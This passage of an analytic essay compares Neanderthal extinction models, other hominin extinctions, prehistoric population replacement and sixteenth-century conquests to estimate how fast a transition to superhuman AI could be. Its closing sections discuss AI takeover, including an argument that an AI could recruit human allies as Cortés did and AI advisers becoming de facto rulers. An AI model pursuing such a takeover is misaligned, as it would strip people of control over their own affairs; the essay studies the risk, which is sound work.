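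| Europe, longest in the usual range (Live Science) | 7,000 | 1.75% | 280 |
| Europe, counted from Mandrin (Djakovic and colleagues) | 14,000 | 3.5% | 560 |

The Neanderthals disappeared quickly relative to how long they had existed. Their overlap with modern humans lasted 2,600 to 7,000 years, about 0.7 to 1.8 percent of their existence, which is equivalent to the last six to seventeen months of an eighty-year life. A geologist could fairly call that sudden. But if the Neanderthals had evolved only 200,000 years ago, the same disappearance would count as half as sudden.

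Measured in generations, the Neanderthals' disappearance was slow. Their overlap with modern humans lasted about 100 to 280 generations, or 90 to 240 with the 29-year generation that Sümer and colleagues assume. Going back that far from today would take us at least to the sixth century BC, and at most to a time before writing. Only local events could have been sudden on the scale of a human life.

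If the Neanderthal population fell by 90 percent over the 2,500 years of steep decline, it would have shrunk by about 2.3 percent per generation. Live Science puts their communities at fewer than 20 adults, so an average group of about that size would have lost one adult roughly every two generations, too few for anyone to distinguish from ordinary bad luck.

The average doesn't describe what any one group experienced. Some groups must have seen their last children die, met strangers, or found that the people in the next valley no longer came. They could have understood that their own group was in trouble, but they couldn't have known that the same thing was happening from Spain to the Caucasus. The arrival of strangers wasn't a reliable warning either. If the tooth from Mandrin belonged to a modern human, as its excavators think, the first modern humans in the Rhône valley soon vanished,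 and Neanderthals lived there for about another 10,000 years.

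## Why did they disappear, and how large an advantage did it take?

The Neanderthals disappeared from most of Europe after modern humans had reached the continent, but this doesn't prove that modern humans were the cause. Some researchers think modern humans took the Neanderthals' land and food. Others blame the climate, the Neanderthals' small numbers, or gradual replacement or absorption by immigrants. Researchers have modeled all these processes mathematically, and most of the models can reproduce the disappearance. The models differ in how large an advantage modern humans needed, and in several they needed none.

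### Competition and climate

According to the ecological principle of *competitive exclusion*, two populations that live on the same limiting resources cannot coexist indefinitely, so the one with the advantage displaces the other. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) tested whether this principle or climate change better explains the Neanderthals' disappearance. They treated each population's way of life as if it were a species and used ecological software to predict where each population could live, based on the locations of dated archaeological sites, the terrain, and simulated climates for three periods between 43,300 and 36,500 years ago. The middle period was very cold and the other two were milder.

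In the first two periods, Neanderthals and modern humans lived in broadly similar conditions. In the third, modern humans spread into a wider range of conditions while Neanderthals retreated to the Mediterranean. Banks and colleagues tested whether the climate had driven them there. They took the conditions Neanderthals had lived in during the cold period and mapped where those conditions occurred in the milder period that followed. The suitable area had grown, but Neanderthals occupied only a small part of it. The researchers concluded that competition with modern humans had kept them out of the rest.

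This test relied on only five Neanderthal sites. The map predicted three or four of them, depending on how strictly one reads the map. A random map would do as well 6 to 14 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent cutoff, although the paper describes the prediction as better than chance. According to more recent dating, most or all Neanderthals were also already dead when the third period began 38,600 years ago. Even a perfect result would have ruled out only climate as the cause. The map would look the same if a disease had killed the Neanderthals and modern humans had moved into the empty land.

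A more recent model also counts against climate as the cause, but gives competition a smaller role. In *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026) mapped the best habitat for each population in cold and mild periods, along with the networks that could have linked its groups. Both populations had good habitat available in both kinds of period. Their preferences differed slightly, and the researchers concluded that competition for resources "may not have been the primary cause" of the extinction. Ancient Origins' *Study Rules Out Climate and Competition as Sole Causes of Neanderthal Extinction* reports that the overlap never exceeded 5 percent of the habitat available to either population.

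However, a small overlap could itself be a result of competition, because these models infer people's preferences from where they lived. If modern humans had kept Neanderthals out of the best valleys, the two groups' sites would also differ. Burke and colleagues think modern humans may have played a more active part in the Neanderthals' disappearance from western Europe, where the overlap included some of the core regions. In south-eastern Europe, Neanderthal groups had weaker links with each other and may have been more vulnerable to bad luck. Burke describes such links as a safety net that let groups exchange news about migrating animals, find partners, and use each other's territory in a crisis.

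Climate may still have seriously harmed Neanderthals in particular regions. Shao and colleagues simulated the populations of Spain and Portugal and found that Neanderthals there lived mainly in coastal refuges and were already declining when modern humans arrived. They think an earlier cold period had probably hastened the decline. Neanderthals had recovered from cold periods before that, but by the end modern humans were living on the land Neanderthals would have needed to recover again.

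### Whether small numbers were enough

The whole Neanderthal population may have numbered only 5,000 to 70,000, according to an estimate cited by Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*. They asked whether so small a population could have died out by itself. Their simulation contained no modern humans, and they gave the Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers. They then added three hazards that conservation biologists associate with small populations:

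- inbreeding, which makes children more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene;
- *demographic stochasticity*, or chance variation in births and deaths, which can extinguish a small population without any outside cause;
- Allee effects, which occur when a population becomes so sparse that its members struggle to find partners, or helpers for hunting and childcare.

The simulations covered starting populations of 50 to 5,000 Neanderthals, with ten runs of up to 10,000 years for each size. Inbreeding put only the populations that started with 50 at risk, assuming Neanderthals carried about as many harmful recessive genes as people do today.

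Allee effects were much more dangerous. In the simulation, a third of women give birth each year when the population is large. In a population of size N, this share falls to ⅓ × N/(N + A), where A is the strength of the effect, so the average gap between births is 3 × (1 + A/N) years. When the population started at 1,000 people, all ten runs ended in extinction once A reached 301. At that value, the gap starts at 3.9 years, which is within the range of 2.3 to 5.4 years among recent hunter-gatherers. But as the population shrinks, the gap lengthens to 4.8 years at 500 people and 6.6 years at 250, and the lower birth rate shrinks the population further.

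Nobody has measured A in humans, so the simulation shows that the Neanderthals could have died out this way but gives little evidence about whether they did. The timing is also a problem. Vaesen and colleagues cite genetic evidence that the Neanderthals' effective population was already down to a few thousand about 400,000 years ago and stayed there almost until the end. If small numbers would reliably have killed them within 10,000 years, they should have died out long before they met modern humans, so something probably changed. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans may have settled between Neanderthal groups and cut them off from one another. This would have made every hazard on the list worse, even if the two populations never competed for food.

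In *Living on the edge*, Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019) looked for changes in birth and death rates that could have caused the extinction. They started with 35,000 women in three regions, chose rates that kept the population stable, and then changed one rate at a time until the population died out in the target time. They counted it as extinct when it fell below 5,000. The table shows the results of lowering only the birth rate of the youngest mothers, aged 18 to 20.

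| Fall in the youngest mothers' birth rate | Target time to extinction | Simulations that ended in extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 26% |
| 2.7% | 10,000 years | 53% |
| 5% | 6,000 years | 75% |
| 8% | 4,000 years | 93% |

Infant survival mattered even more. A drop of 0.4 percent was enough to cause extinction in 10,000 years, and a drop of 1 percent in almost 6,000. The archaeologist April Nowell told Live Science that a drop of 1.5 percent could have led to extinction within 2,000 years.

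These changes have such large effects partly because the model starts with a population that only just replaces itself, so any lasting fall in births or survival would eventually wipe it out. When a real population shrinks, the survivors often have more land and game each, and more of their children live, but the model leaves this out.

Some geneticists suspect that low genetic diversity contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. Cosimo Posth raised this possibility in the Royal Belgian Institute of Natural Sciences' *Europe’s Late Neanderthals descended from a single population* (2026), after his team found that almost all late Neanderthals belonged to one maternal line. But three months later, *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* reported that harmful mutations had not become significantly more common between early and late Neanderthals. The researchers also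 sequenced the genome of a Neanderthal from Goyet in Belgium in detail and found no sign of recent inbreeding, unlike in earlier Neanderthals from Siberia.

This is good evidence against a slow genetic decay over tens of thousands of years. It doesn't rule out a constant handicap, and Vaesen and colleagues cite an estimate that inbreeding had made Neanderthals at least 40 percent less fit than modern humans. It also reveals little about the very end, because the two best genomes from late Neanderthals are both about 45,000 years old, roughly when the final decline began.

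### Replacement without an advantage

Modern humans could also have replaced the Neanderthals through chance and repeated migration. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) assumes that Europe and the Levant have room for a fixed number of bands, all Neanderthal at first. At each step of the model, one band dies out at random and a copy of another randomly chosen band takes over its territory. Neither population is better at surviving or spreading. Occasionally a band of modern humans arrives from Africa and may take over a vacant territory.

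Even if neither group has an advantage, the Neanderthals always disappear in the end. More modern humans eventually arrive in Europe if the earlier ones die out, whereas there are no other Neanderthals to replace those who die out.

Kolodny and Feldman then asked whether this would have happened quickly enough. They assumed that the two populations coexisted for 12,000 years and that Europe held 5,000 people in bands of 50. Under these assumptions, they would reject the model only if each territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years, which they considered implausibly slow. But most estimates of the overlap in Europe are well below 12,000 years. If the overlap lasted 5,000 years, each territory would have to change hands at least once every 200 years or so for the model to pass the same test. That may have happened, but chance alone could then explain the disappearance only over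 a narrower range of rates.

Kolodny and Feldman argue that chance could explain the steady advance by modern humans that the archaeological record seems to show, even though one might expect chance to produce an erratic history. We are looking only at a history that ended in replacement. Among their simulations with that ending, many show a steady advance in the final phase, although no band had any advantage over another.

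This model is neutral only at the level of individual bands. The modern human population has an enormous advantage, because it can send out migrants indefinitely and the Neanderthals cannot. Kolodny and Feldman also tried migration in both directions. When the rates were equal, the population from the larger region won even more often than its share of the total numbers would suggest.

### Absorption

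If enough Neanderthals had children with modern humans, they may have been absorbed into the modern human population rather than dying out in the ordinary sense. Geneticists use the term *admixture* for interbreeding that leaves one population's DNA in another. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) calculates how long it would take to dilute the Neanderthals' DNA almost to nothing. In the model, small groups of modern humans join Neanderthal communities at regular intervals and replace an equal number of residents. Everyone then interbreeds freely, and neither population's genes give it an advantage.

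If newcomers make up a share χ of the community at each arrival, Neanderthal gene variants make up (1 − χ)<sup>j</sup> of the total after j arrivals. With χ at 5 percent, the Neanderthal share falls by half after about 14 arrivals. After 103 arrivals it is 0.5 percent, and 99 percent of people carry two modern human copies of any given gene. With one arrival per century, this takes 10,300 years. Amadei and colleagues find that newcomer shares between 0.8 and 8 percent give near-complete replacement within 10,000 to 30,000 years.

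Even the short end of this range is longer than most estimates of the overlap in Europe. If newcomers arrived once a century, each group would have to make up about 10 percent of the community for the process to finish in 5,000 years. The researchers justify the longer period by counting earlier contact in the Levant.

DNA from the last Neanderthals is a more serious problem for the model. If the model is right, most communities should have had mostly modern human ancestry by 40,000 years ago. But researchers now have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived within the last 50,000 years, and none had recent modern human ancestors. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* describes a detailed search for modern human DNA in ten of them. If modern humans had joined their communities at any time in the previous 500 generations, the researchers would have expected to find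 several stretches of modern human DNA longer than one centimorgan, a unit of genetic distance. The longest stretch they found that might be modern human was 0.41 centimorgans, and pieces this short could come from much older contact or from ancestors both populations shared.

Amadei and colleagues acknowledge that some genetic data seem to conflict with their model. A late Neanderthal from Croatia had less modern human ancestry than one who lived in Siberia some 80,000 years earlier. The researchers suggest that the late Neanderthals with known DNA came from isolated communities that the newcomers had never joined. A few such communities would be unsurprising, but it's hard to believe that all 16 individuals came from them if mixing had transformed nearly everyone else.

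Sixteen is still a small sample. If a fifth of late Neanderthals had recent modern human ancestors, the chance that a random sample of 16 would include none of them is only about 3 percent. If a tenth did, the chance is about 19 percent. The real sample also isn't random, since many of these individuals came from neighbouring sites in Belgium. So the evidence counts strongly against widespread dilution in north-western Europe, but some mixed communities may have existed there, and more may have existed elsewhere.

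It also leaves open a different kind of absorption, in which Neanderthals or their children joined modern human groups. All 13 modern humans from Eurasia with known genomes older than 40,000 years had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. If young Neanderthals left home to live with the newcomers, their own communities would have shrunk without gaining any modern human DNA. Other explanations for the imbalance include a preference for certain partners and lower survival among some of the children.

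### Is population size a cause at all?

A general objection to demographic explanations of the extinction is that whatever destroys a population does so through births, deaths and migration. Amadei and colleagues accept that demographic effects cannot be fully separated from the environment or from relations between the two populations. If modern humans took the best hunting grounds, for example, Neanderthal mothers would have eaten less and had fewer surviving children. An archaeologist could correctly describe this as competition and a demographer as a fall in fertility.

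The objection applies to most of these models. Degioanni and colleagues calculate how far fertility had to fall, but don't explain why it fell. Kolodny and Feldman assume that Africa had more people and that people kept migrating out of it. If modern humans were more numerous because they were better at finding food, their ability is still part of the explanation, though indirectly.

The models are still useful for checking a common inference. Many studies assume that modern humans must have been superior in some way because they survived and the Neanderthals did not, and then look for the superior trait. Kolodny and Feldman show that the same outcome can occur without any such trait, so anyone who thinks modern humans won because they were cleverer needs separate evidence that they were.

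### Were modern humans cleverer?

There is some evidence that Neanderthal brains worked differently from modern human brains, though most of it is indirect. Nowell (2023), in *Rethinking Neandertals*, reviews several recent studies. One group reconstructed Neanderthal brains and found that part of the cerebellum was smaller than in modern humans. They inferred that Neanderthals thought less flexibly, had more limited memories and found language harder to process. Another group put the Neanderthal version of a single gene into human stem cells and grew them into tiny clumps of brain tissue. The clumps had a different shape from those grown with the modern human version, and their neurons began firing sooner. Other studies suggest that modern human brains produce more neurons and that their stem cells divide with fewer errors.

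None of these studies measures how well a Neanderthal could plan a hunt or learn a skill. A clump of cells with one altered gene is very different from a mind, and inferring memory from skull shape is risky. Nowell cites researchers who think Neanderthals did not differ significantly from modern humans in cognition. More researchers agree that the two had similar capacities for speech and hearing, though some dispute this too. Some Neanderthals buried their dead, and a site in Croatia contained what may be a Neanderthal necklace.

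Nowell thinks it is too soon to say whether the new studies will lead to a consensus. She also describes how the extinction has distorted the debate. Nineteenth-century Europeans took extinction as a sign of inferiority, and used the Neanderthals' fate to justify displacing and even exterminating other peoples. If the main evidence that Neanderthals were less able is that they died out, it is circular to explain their extinction by a lack of ability.

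Any difference in ability need not have been in individual intelligence. If Burke and colleagues are right about networks, equally clever people could have fared differently because some had more neighbours to turn to in a bad year.

### How small an advantage would do

We can calculate how large an advantage modern humans needed without knowing what it was. Suppose the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals grows by a factor of 1 + s in each generation. As modern humans go from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent, the ratio rises from 1 to 99 to 99 to 1, a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. This takes ln(9,801)/ln(1 + s) generations.

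With s at 10 percent, the replacement takes about 96 generations, or 2,400 years at 25 years per generation. With s at 2 percent, it takes 464 generations, or 11,600 years. If each native couple raises two children who survive to have children, an s of 10 percent means that newcomers raise one extra such child for every five couples, and 2 percent means one for every 25 couples.

We can also estimate s from the time the replacement took. If it took between 2,600 and 7,000 years, the usual range for the overlap in Europe, s was between about 9 and 3 percent. Ordinary population growth could easily have produced an advantage of this size. The hunter-gatherers in Vaesen and colleagues' basic model, without inbreeding or Allee effects, grow by about 0.8 percent a year, or 22 percent per generation. If modern humans had grown at that rate while the Neanderthals had only enough children to replace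 themselves, the process would have taken less than 1,200 years.

Better hunting, a disease that mainly killed Neanderthals, or a steady flow of immigrants could all produce the same value of s, so we can't tell from s where the advantage came from. The formula also assumes that s stays constant and that the two populations share one territory. The real replacement happened at different times in different places, so s is best read as an average.

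| Years from the start | Newcomers' share, s = 10% | Newcomers' share, s = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 600 | 9% | 2% |
| 1,200 | 49% | 3% |
| 1,800 | 91% | 4% |
| 2,400 | 99% | 6% |
| 5,800 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 11,600 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Each column follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a slow finish. In the 10 percent column, the newcomers go from a tenth of the population to nine-tenths in about 1,150 years, less than half the total time. The advantage is the same in every generation, but it changes the shares most when both populations are large.

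In the archaeological record, even this curve could look like a sudden break. The uncertainty in a single radiocarbon date can cover nearly the whole replacement. Suppose a valley yields three human bones, one from the start of the process and the others from 1,000 and 2,000 years later. Newcomers make up 1 percent of the population at the first date, 31 percent at the second and 95 percent at the third. The bones will most likely come from two Neanderthals and then a modern human, the same sequence that a takeover in a single year could leave.

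## Can past human extinctions serve as a model for AI?

One replacement can't show how fast replacements usually go, so anyone using the Neanderthals as a model for AI should look at other cases too. Several other kinds of human lived in Africa, Asia and Europe during the past two million years, and only *Homo sapiens* is left. Within our own species, some peoples have also replaced or conquered others, recently enough that we can date the events to within a few centuries or even a few months.

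### The other extinct humans

*Homo erectus* arrived on Java more than a million years ago and lasted longer there than any other human species. It had essentially vanished everywhere else by about 400,000 years ago, according to *Researchers determine age for last known settlement by a direct ancestor* (2019). But *Past Extinctions of Homo Species Coincided with Increased Vulnerability to Climatic Change* (Raia, Mondanaro and colleagues, 2020) lists possible remains from China that are only 154,000 to 185,000 years old.

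The last known group of *Homo erectus* left twelve skull caps and two shin bones at Ngandong on Java. Rizal, Westaway and Zaim (2019) dated the layer that contained them in *Last appearance of Homo erectus at Ngandong, Java, 117,000–108,000 years ago*. Architexturez reports that Russell Ciochon, who worked on the study, said the team had dated the last occurrence of the species but couldn't claim to have dated its extinction. Others may have survived for thousands of years longer without leaving any bones found so far. Modern humans reached Java only about 60,000 years ago, by the dates Raia and colleagues use, so tens of thousands of years probably separated the two species there.

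*Homo floresiensis*, a species about 1.1 metres tall, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. Its ancestors had reached the island by about a million years ago, according to *Early evolution of small body size in Homo floresiensis*. In 2016, the review *Hominin interbreeding and the evolution of human variation* still said the species survived until about 10,000 years ago. *A near-continuous archaeological record of Pleistocene human occupation at Leang Bulu Bettue* now puts the most recent fossils at about 50,000 years old. The estimated date of extinction has moved back by some 40,000 years, several times the length of the Neanderthals' overlap with modern humans in Europe.

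*Homo floresiensis* gave way to *Homo sapiens* at Liang Bua, a cave on Flores, between 50,000 and 47,000 years ago, according to *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal*. Around the same time, toolmakers there switched to a finer stone, and the island's pygmy elephants and giant storks died out. A volcanic eruption separates the older layers from the newer ones. Modern humans may have displaced *H. floresiensis*, but the eruption or the loss of the elephants could also have killed it off before *Homo sapiens* arrived.

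Even less is known about the other two. *Homo luzonensis*, another small species, lived in the Philippines, and its few fossils don't show how or how quickly it disappeared. The Denisovans, relatives of the Neanderthals, lived in Asia. *The archaeology of climate change* places their extinction about 47,000 years ago, at the end of an abrupt cold period. It gives the same date for the Neanderthals, who probably survived for another 7,000 years, so its date for the Denisovans is at best a rough guide.

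### Extinction without a rival

Raia and colleagues asked whether climate change could explain the earlier extinctions. They combined a large database of fossils and stone tools with a simulation of past climates to measure the range of climates each species occupied in successive periods. For *Homo erectus*, *Homo heidelbergensis* (a probable ancestor of the Neanderthals) and the Neanderthals, this range narrowed sharply in the last period before they disappeared. It didn't narrow for *Homo sapiens*, or for two early African species that probably evolved into later ones.

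A narrower range could mean that a rival had taken the rest, so the researchers ran a second test. They used the climates each species lived in during its second-to-last period to predict how badly the climate of its last period would affect it. In this test, all three extinct species were more vulnerable than *Homo sapiens*, though the Neanderthals were the least vulnerable of the three. The researchers concluded that climate change was the main cause of extinction in past human species, and that competition with modern humans probably made things worse for the Neanderthals.

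The evidence is too coarse to support so firm a conclusion. The researchers had only 61 securely attributed records of *Homo erectus*, and they used periods of around 100,000 years for this species, long enough for the climate to swing from warm to glacial and back. The timing of the Neanderthals' extinction is also a difficulty. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* estimates that the area with a suitable climate had shrunk about as far on two earlier occasions, roughly 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and they survived both. The paper suggests that the arrival of modern humans may have made the difference.

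*Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis* seem to have died out without meeting modern humans, so a human species can disappear without being displaced by a more capable one. This makes it riskier to infer from the Neanderthals' extinction that modern humans caused it. But the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis* seem to have disappeared within about 10,000 years of one another, as modern humans were spreading across Eurasia. That would be a remarkable coincidence if modern humans had nothing to do with it, unless the same changes in climate helped them spread and harmed the other species. *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, a 2024 statistical study, leaves open whether repeated replacement of one species by another or pulses of climate change better explain the pattern of extinctions in our genus.

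None of these cases reveals much about how quickly the species died out. In the analysis by Raia and colleagues, the Neanderthals' range of climates shrank over 1,000 to 2,000 years, while that of the two older species shrank over periods about a hundred times as long. The researchers attribute most of this difference to the quality of the fossil record. The few surviving bones could look the same whether a species died out in a century or dwindled for 50,000 years.

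### Britain in the third millennium BC

The replacement of Britain's first farmers is much better documented. From about 2450 BC, people in Britain began to bury their dead with bell-shaped pots and with copper and gold objects, a set of customs that archaeologists call the Bell Beaker complex. In *The return of the Beaker Folk?*, Armit and Reich (2021) describe DNA from before and after the change. None of 51 earlier farmers had ancestry from the steppe north of the Black Sea, but all 37 people from Beaker graves and all 67 from the following centuries did. They estimate that 93 percent of the gene pool had been replaced.

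Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026) traced the newcomers to the area around the lower Rhine and Meuse in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*. They estimate that by the Early Bronze Age, Britain's earlier farmers accounted for at most 8 percent of the population's ancestry, and possibly none. By this measure, the farmers fared little better than the Neanderthals, although the people who replaced them belonged to their own species.

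Armit and Reich offer two possible timetables. In the first, migrants brought the new customs with them and replaced the farmers between about 2450 and 2100 BC, or faster. In the second, people with steppe ancestry gradually moved into Britain from perhaps 2700 BC, and the process ended as late as 2000 BC. The replacement would have taken about 350 years in the first case and 700 in the second, or about 14 and 28 generations.

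It's hard to choose between these because few bones survive from the crucial centuries, as the farmers mostly cremated their dead or left the bodies exposed. Vuković, Bernhardsson and colleagues sequenced the DNA of 30 people from south-western England for *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers* (2026). Those who lived before 3100 BC had the old ancestry and those who lived after about 2550 BC had the new, but the sample included no one from the 550 years in between. One of the earliest newcomers was a woman buried at Sale's Lot in Gloucestershire, in a mound that was already about a thousand years old when she died.

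Nothing in the record points to a war of conquest. Armit and Reich report no mass graves or battle sites from the period, and no rise in violent injuries. The newcomers may have met little resistance because few people were left. Burnt cereal grains become much rarer after about 3350 BC and again after 2850 BC, which suggests that farming, and probably the population, had collapsed long before the Beaker pots appeared. Exhausted soil, a worse climate and new diseases may all have contributed. Something similar seems to have happened in northern France, where *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* links a large change in ancestry after 2900 BC to an earlier decline in population.

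Other populations lasted much longer. When farmers from Anatolia spread through Europe between 6500 and 4000 BC, they replaced 70 to 100 percent of the local hunter-gatherers' ancestry in most places. But in the wetlands of the Netherlands and neighbouring areas, Olalde and colleagues found people who still had about half their ancestry from hunter-gatherers, some 3,000 years after that much had become rare elsewhere. Women from farming communities had joined them and probably brought new skills. The marshes suited fishing and hunting better than the newcomers' kind of farming, so the farmers had little advantage. After the Beaker complex arrived, sometime after 2500 BC, newcomers replaced 82 to 87 percent of the ancestry in this region as well, perhaps within a few centuries.

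### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

The conquests of the early sixteenth century were faster still. In 2020, Kokotajlo offered three of them as precedents for a takeover by AI. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men (600 according to the textbook chapter Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*) and set out to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. He took the emperor hostage but lost control of the capital, Tenochtitlán, and had to fight his way out. He returned and captured it in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1 percent of his army or less. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

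Francisco Pizarro began the conquest of the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He ambushed and captured the emperor, and the city of Cuzco fell the following year. The Spanish then ruled through puppets, put down rebellions and fought among themselves, and they did not fully dominate the region until 1572. Kokotajlo's third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who helped draw up a plan in 1506 for Portugal to seize the most important ports around the Indian Ocean. He had largely carried it out by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies with more cannon.

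Kokotajlo argues that better weapons alone can't explain these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have conquered Mexico, and suspects that the conquerors' experience of such expeditions made them better at strategy and diplomacy. If so, an AI might need only a modest advantage over its opponents, and could use human allies much as Cortés used the Aztecs' enemies. Kokotajlo says he isn't a historian, and that these cases are only suggestive evidence about AI.

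Several readers objected that disease explained much of the conquistadors' victories. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox arrived after Cortés had captured the emperor, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, however, attributes the fall of Tenochtitlán as much to smallpox as to military resources and strategy. An epidemic that killed nine-tenths of the Aztecs would still have left hundreds of them for every Spaniard, but a society that has lost so many people may be unable to organise a defence. Mexico and Peru are therefore poor evidence that cunning and slightly better weapons are enough. Afonso's campaign is better evidence, though he captured ports and didn't try to conquer the empires behind them.

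Kokotajlo also considered whether he had just picked three lucky conquerors. He thought this unlikely, because all three came from the same small region in the same period. He had started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be similar stories from around that time, and then found Afonso. This is a sensible check, but a search for successful conquests misses the expeditions that failed. It can show that small forces sometimes win quickly, which is all he claims, but not how often they do.

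### What the pace depended on

| Case | What changed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Aztec empire | Control of the capital | About 2 years |
| Indian Ocean ports | Control of trade | About 7 years |
| Inca empire | Control of the whole region | About 40 years |
| Britain | Over 90% of ancestry | 350 to 700 years |
| Neanderthals in Europe | Survival | 2,600 to 7,000 years of overlap |
| Rhine–Meuse wetlands | About half of ancestry remained | About 3,000 years longer than elsewhere |

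Among the cases within our own species, the fastest was more than a thousand times faster than the slowest. Differences in innate intelligence can't explain this, because everyone involved was a modern human. The replacements went faster where the local population had already collapsed, and much more slowly where the newcomers' way of life didn't suit the land. The conquests were fast largely because both empires had rulers the Spaniards could capture and subjects or rivals they could recruit. The Neanderthals had no single ruler whose capture would have given anyone control of them all.

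The table also mixes population replacement with loss of control. Britain's farmers almost disappeared from the population, whereas the Spanish took control of Mexico while they were still a tiny minority. The end of the human era is a loss of control, and eight billion people could lose control to AI without any fall in their numbers. In this respect, Mexico is a closer precedent than the Neanderthals.

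### Problems with the sample

Even with these additions, there are very few cases, and the oldest are dated so poorly that we don't know how fast they happened. The past therefore constrains our estimates for AI less than a single vivid example might suggest, but this is no reason to expect a faster or slower transition.

The disputed causes of the Neanderthals' extinction matter more for the outcome of a transition to superhuman AI than for its pace. A defender of the comparison could argue that the exact cause is unimportant because AI might have at once several of the advantages suggested for modern humans, including greater numbers and faster growth. That's reasonable, but the argument then rests on facts about AI, and the Neanderthal evidence adds little to it.

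The choice of examples is also biased. People cite the Neanderthals because they vanished, and rarely mention the wetland hunter-gatherers, whose communities lasted for millennia beside a more numerous people. Studying only extinctions makes extinction look like the normal result. It may also make change look faster than it was, because an abrupt break in the record attracts more attention than a slow merger.

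A better defence of the analogy is that all the other human species are extinct, so nobody had to select examples from among them. But at least two of those species probably died out before modern humans reached them, and the cases of the British farmers and the Aztecs were still selected from thousands of encounters between peoples. Gorillas have so far survived alongside people.

### How AI differs from a rival population

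Neanderthals and modern humans both took about 25 to 30 years to go from parent to child. This *generation time*, the time that one turn of a feedback loop takes, limited how fast an advantage could spread through a population. The equivalent for AI is the time from one system to its successor, which can be less than a year. Developers can also copy a finished system as soon as they have computers to run it on, whereas a new human worker needs some twenty years to grow up. Both differences point to a faster transition. Copying is limited by the supply of hardware, since chips, power stations and factories take time to build, but people can still add computers much faster than a population can add adults.

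Humans' larger population and wider spread, however, make extinction less likely and probably slower than it was for the Neanderthals. There are now more than 100,000 times as many people as there were Neanderthals, even by the high estimate of 70,000. People live on every continent, and chance variation in births and deaths doesn't threaten them. Numbers offer much less protection against a loss of control, which the Aztecs suffered despite their large population. They also delay a rival that keeps doubling by less than one might expect, since it needs only about 17 more doublings to match a population 100,000 times as large.

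Interbreeding has little bearing on the pace of the transition. Some Neanderthal DNA survives in people today, though Raia and colleagues estimate that modern humans inherited probably less than 2 percent of their DNA from other human species. AI and humans can't have children together, so people couldn't survive in this partial way. AI systems do learn from human writing and might pass on a good deal of human culture. That may comfort people who care most about ideas, but it wouldn't leave humans in charge, and it has no obvious effect on how long the transition would take.

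The largest difference from the Neanderthal case is that people build AI. Neanderthals didn't feed or train modern humans, and had no say in whether they came to Europe. AI depends on human engineers, chip factories and electricity, which gives people a chance to slow or stop its development. This suggests a slower transition for as long as AI depends on people and they are willing to use that control. But people are also investing heavily in making AI more capable, which Neanderthals never did for their rivals, and this suggests a faster transition.

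Kokotajlo's account of the conquests suggests why an AI's dependence on people may not be enough to protect them. Cortés needed his local allies for almost everything, and they could probably have destroyed him early on. But each had reasons to support him against a more familiar enemy, and by the time that enemy had fallen, they could no longer stop him. Kokotajlo imagines a similar conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers. A commenter on his post asked why small groups don't take over countries more often today, and suggested that powerful states might punish anyone who tried. Those states could also restrain an AI if they weren't relying on it themselves.

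### Thirteen doublings

The replacement formula from the Neanderthal case shows why none of this settles how fast the transition to superhuman AI will be. For newcomers to go from 1 percent of a population to 99 percent, their ratio to the natives must double about 13.3 times. The same arithmetic applies to the ratio of work done by AI to work done by people. The total time depends entirely on how long each doubling takes.

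| Doubling time of the ratio | From 1% to 99% | From 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 182 years (Neanderthals, with a 10% advantage per generation) | 2,400 years | 1,150 years |
| 26 years (Britain, if the change took 350 years) | 350 years | 170 years |
| 5 years | 66 years | 32 years |
| 1 year | 13 years | 6 years |
| 4 months | 4.4 years | 2.1 years |

The first two rows come from prehistory, and the others are only illustrations. The replacement in Britain already looks too fast to be explained by births alone, since the newcomers' numbers would have had to double relative to the farmers' in every generation. The newcomers probably kept arriving from the Continent, came in large groups from the start, or spread while the farmers' numbers were still falling.

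The number of generations can't simply be carried over to AI in place of the number of years, because it depends on the size of the advantage. A 10 percent advantage required 96 generations, which would take 48 years if a new generation of AI appeared every six months. But that 10 percent describes the growth of hunter-gatherer populations, and there's no reason to expect the same figure for AI. If the ratio doubled with each generation, the process would take less than seven years.

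The Neanderthals' fate shows that a long-established population can disappear after a close relative arrives, and the conquests show that an empire of millions can lose control to a much smaller force. A small, selected sample is enough to show that these outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are. A *reference class*, or set of comparable past cases, is useful for predicting pace only if its members are reasonably alike. These cases took from two years to several thousand, so Yudkowsky could cite one as a precedent for a sudden transition, and Hanson could cite another for a gradual one.

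## Did human intelligence itself arrive suddenly?

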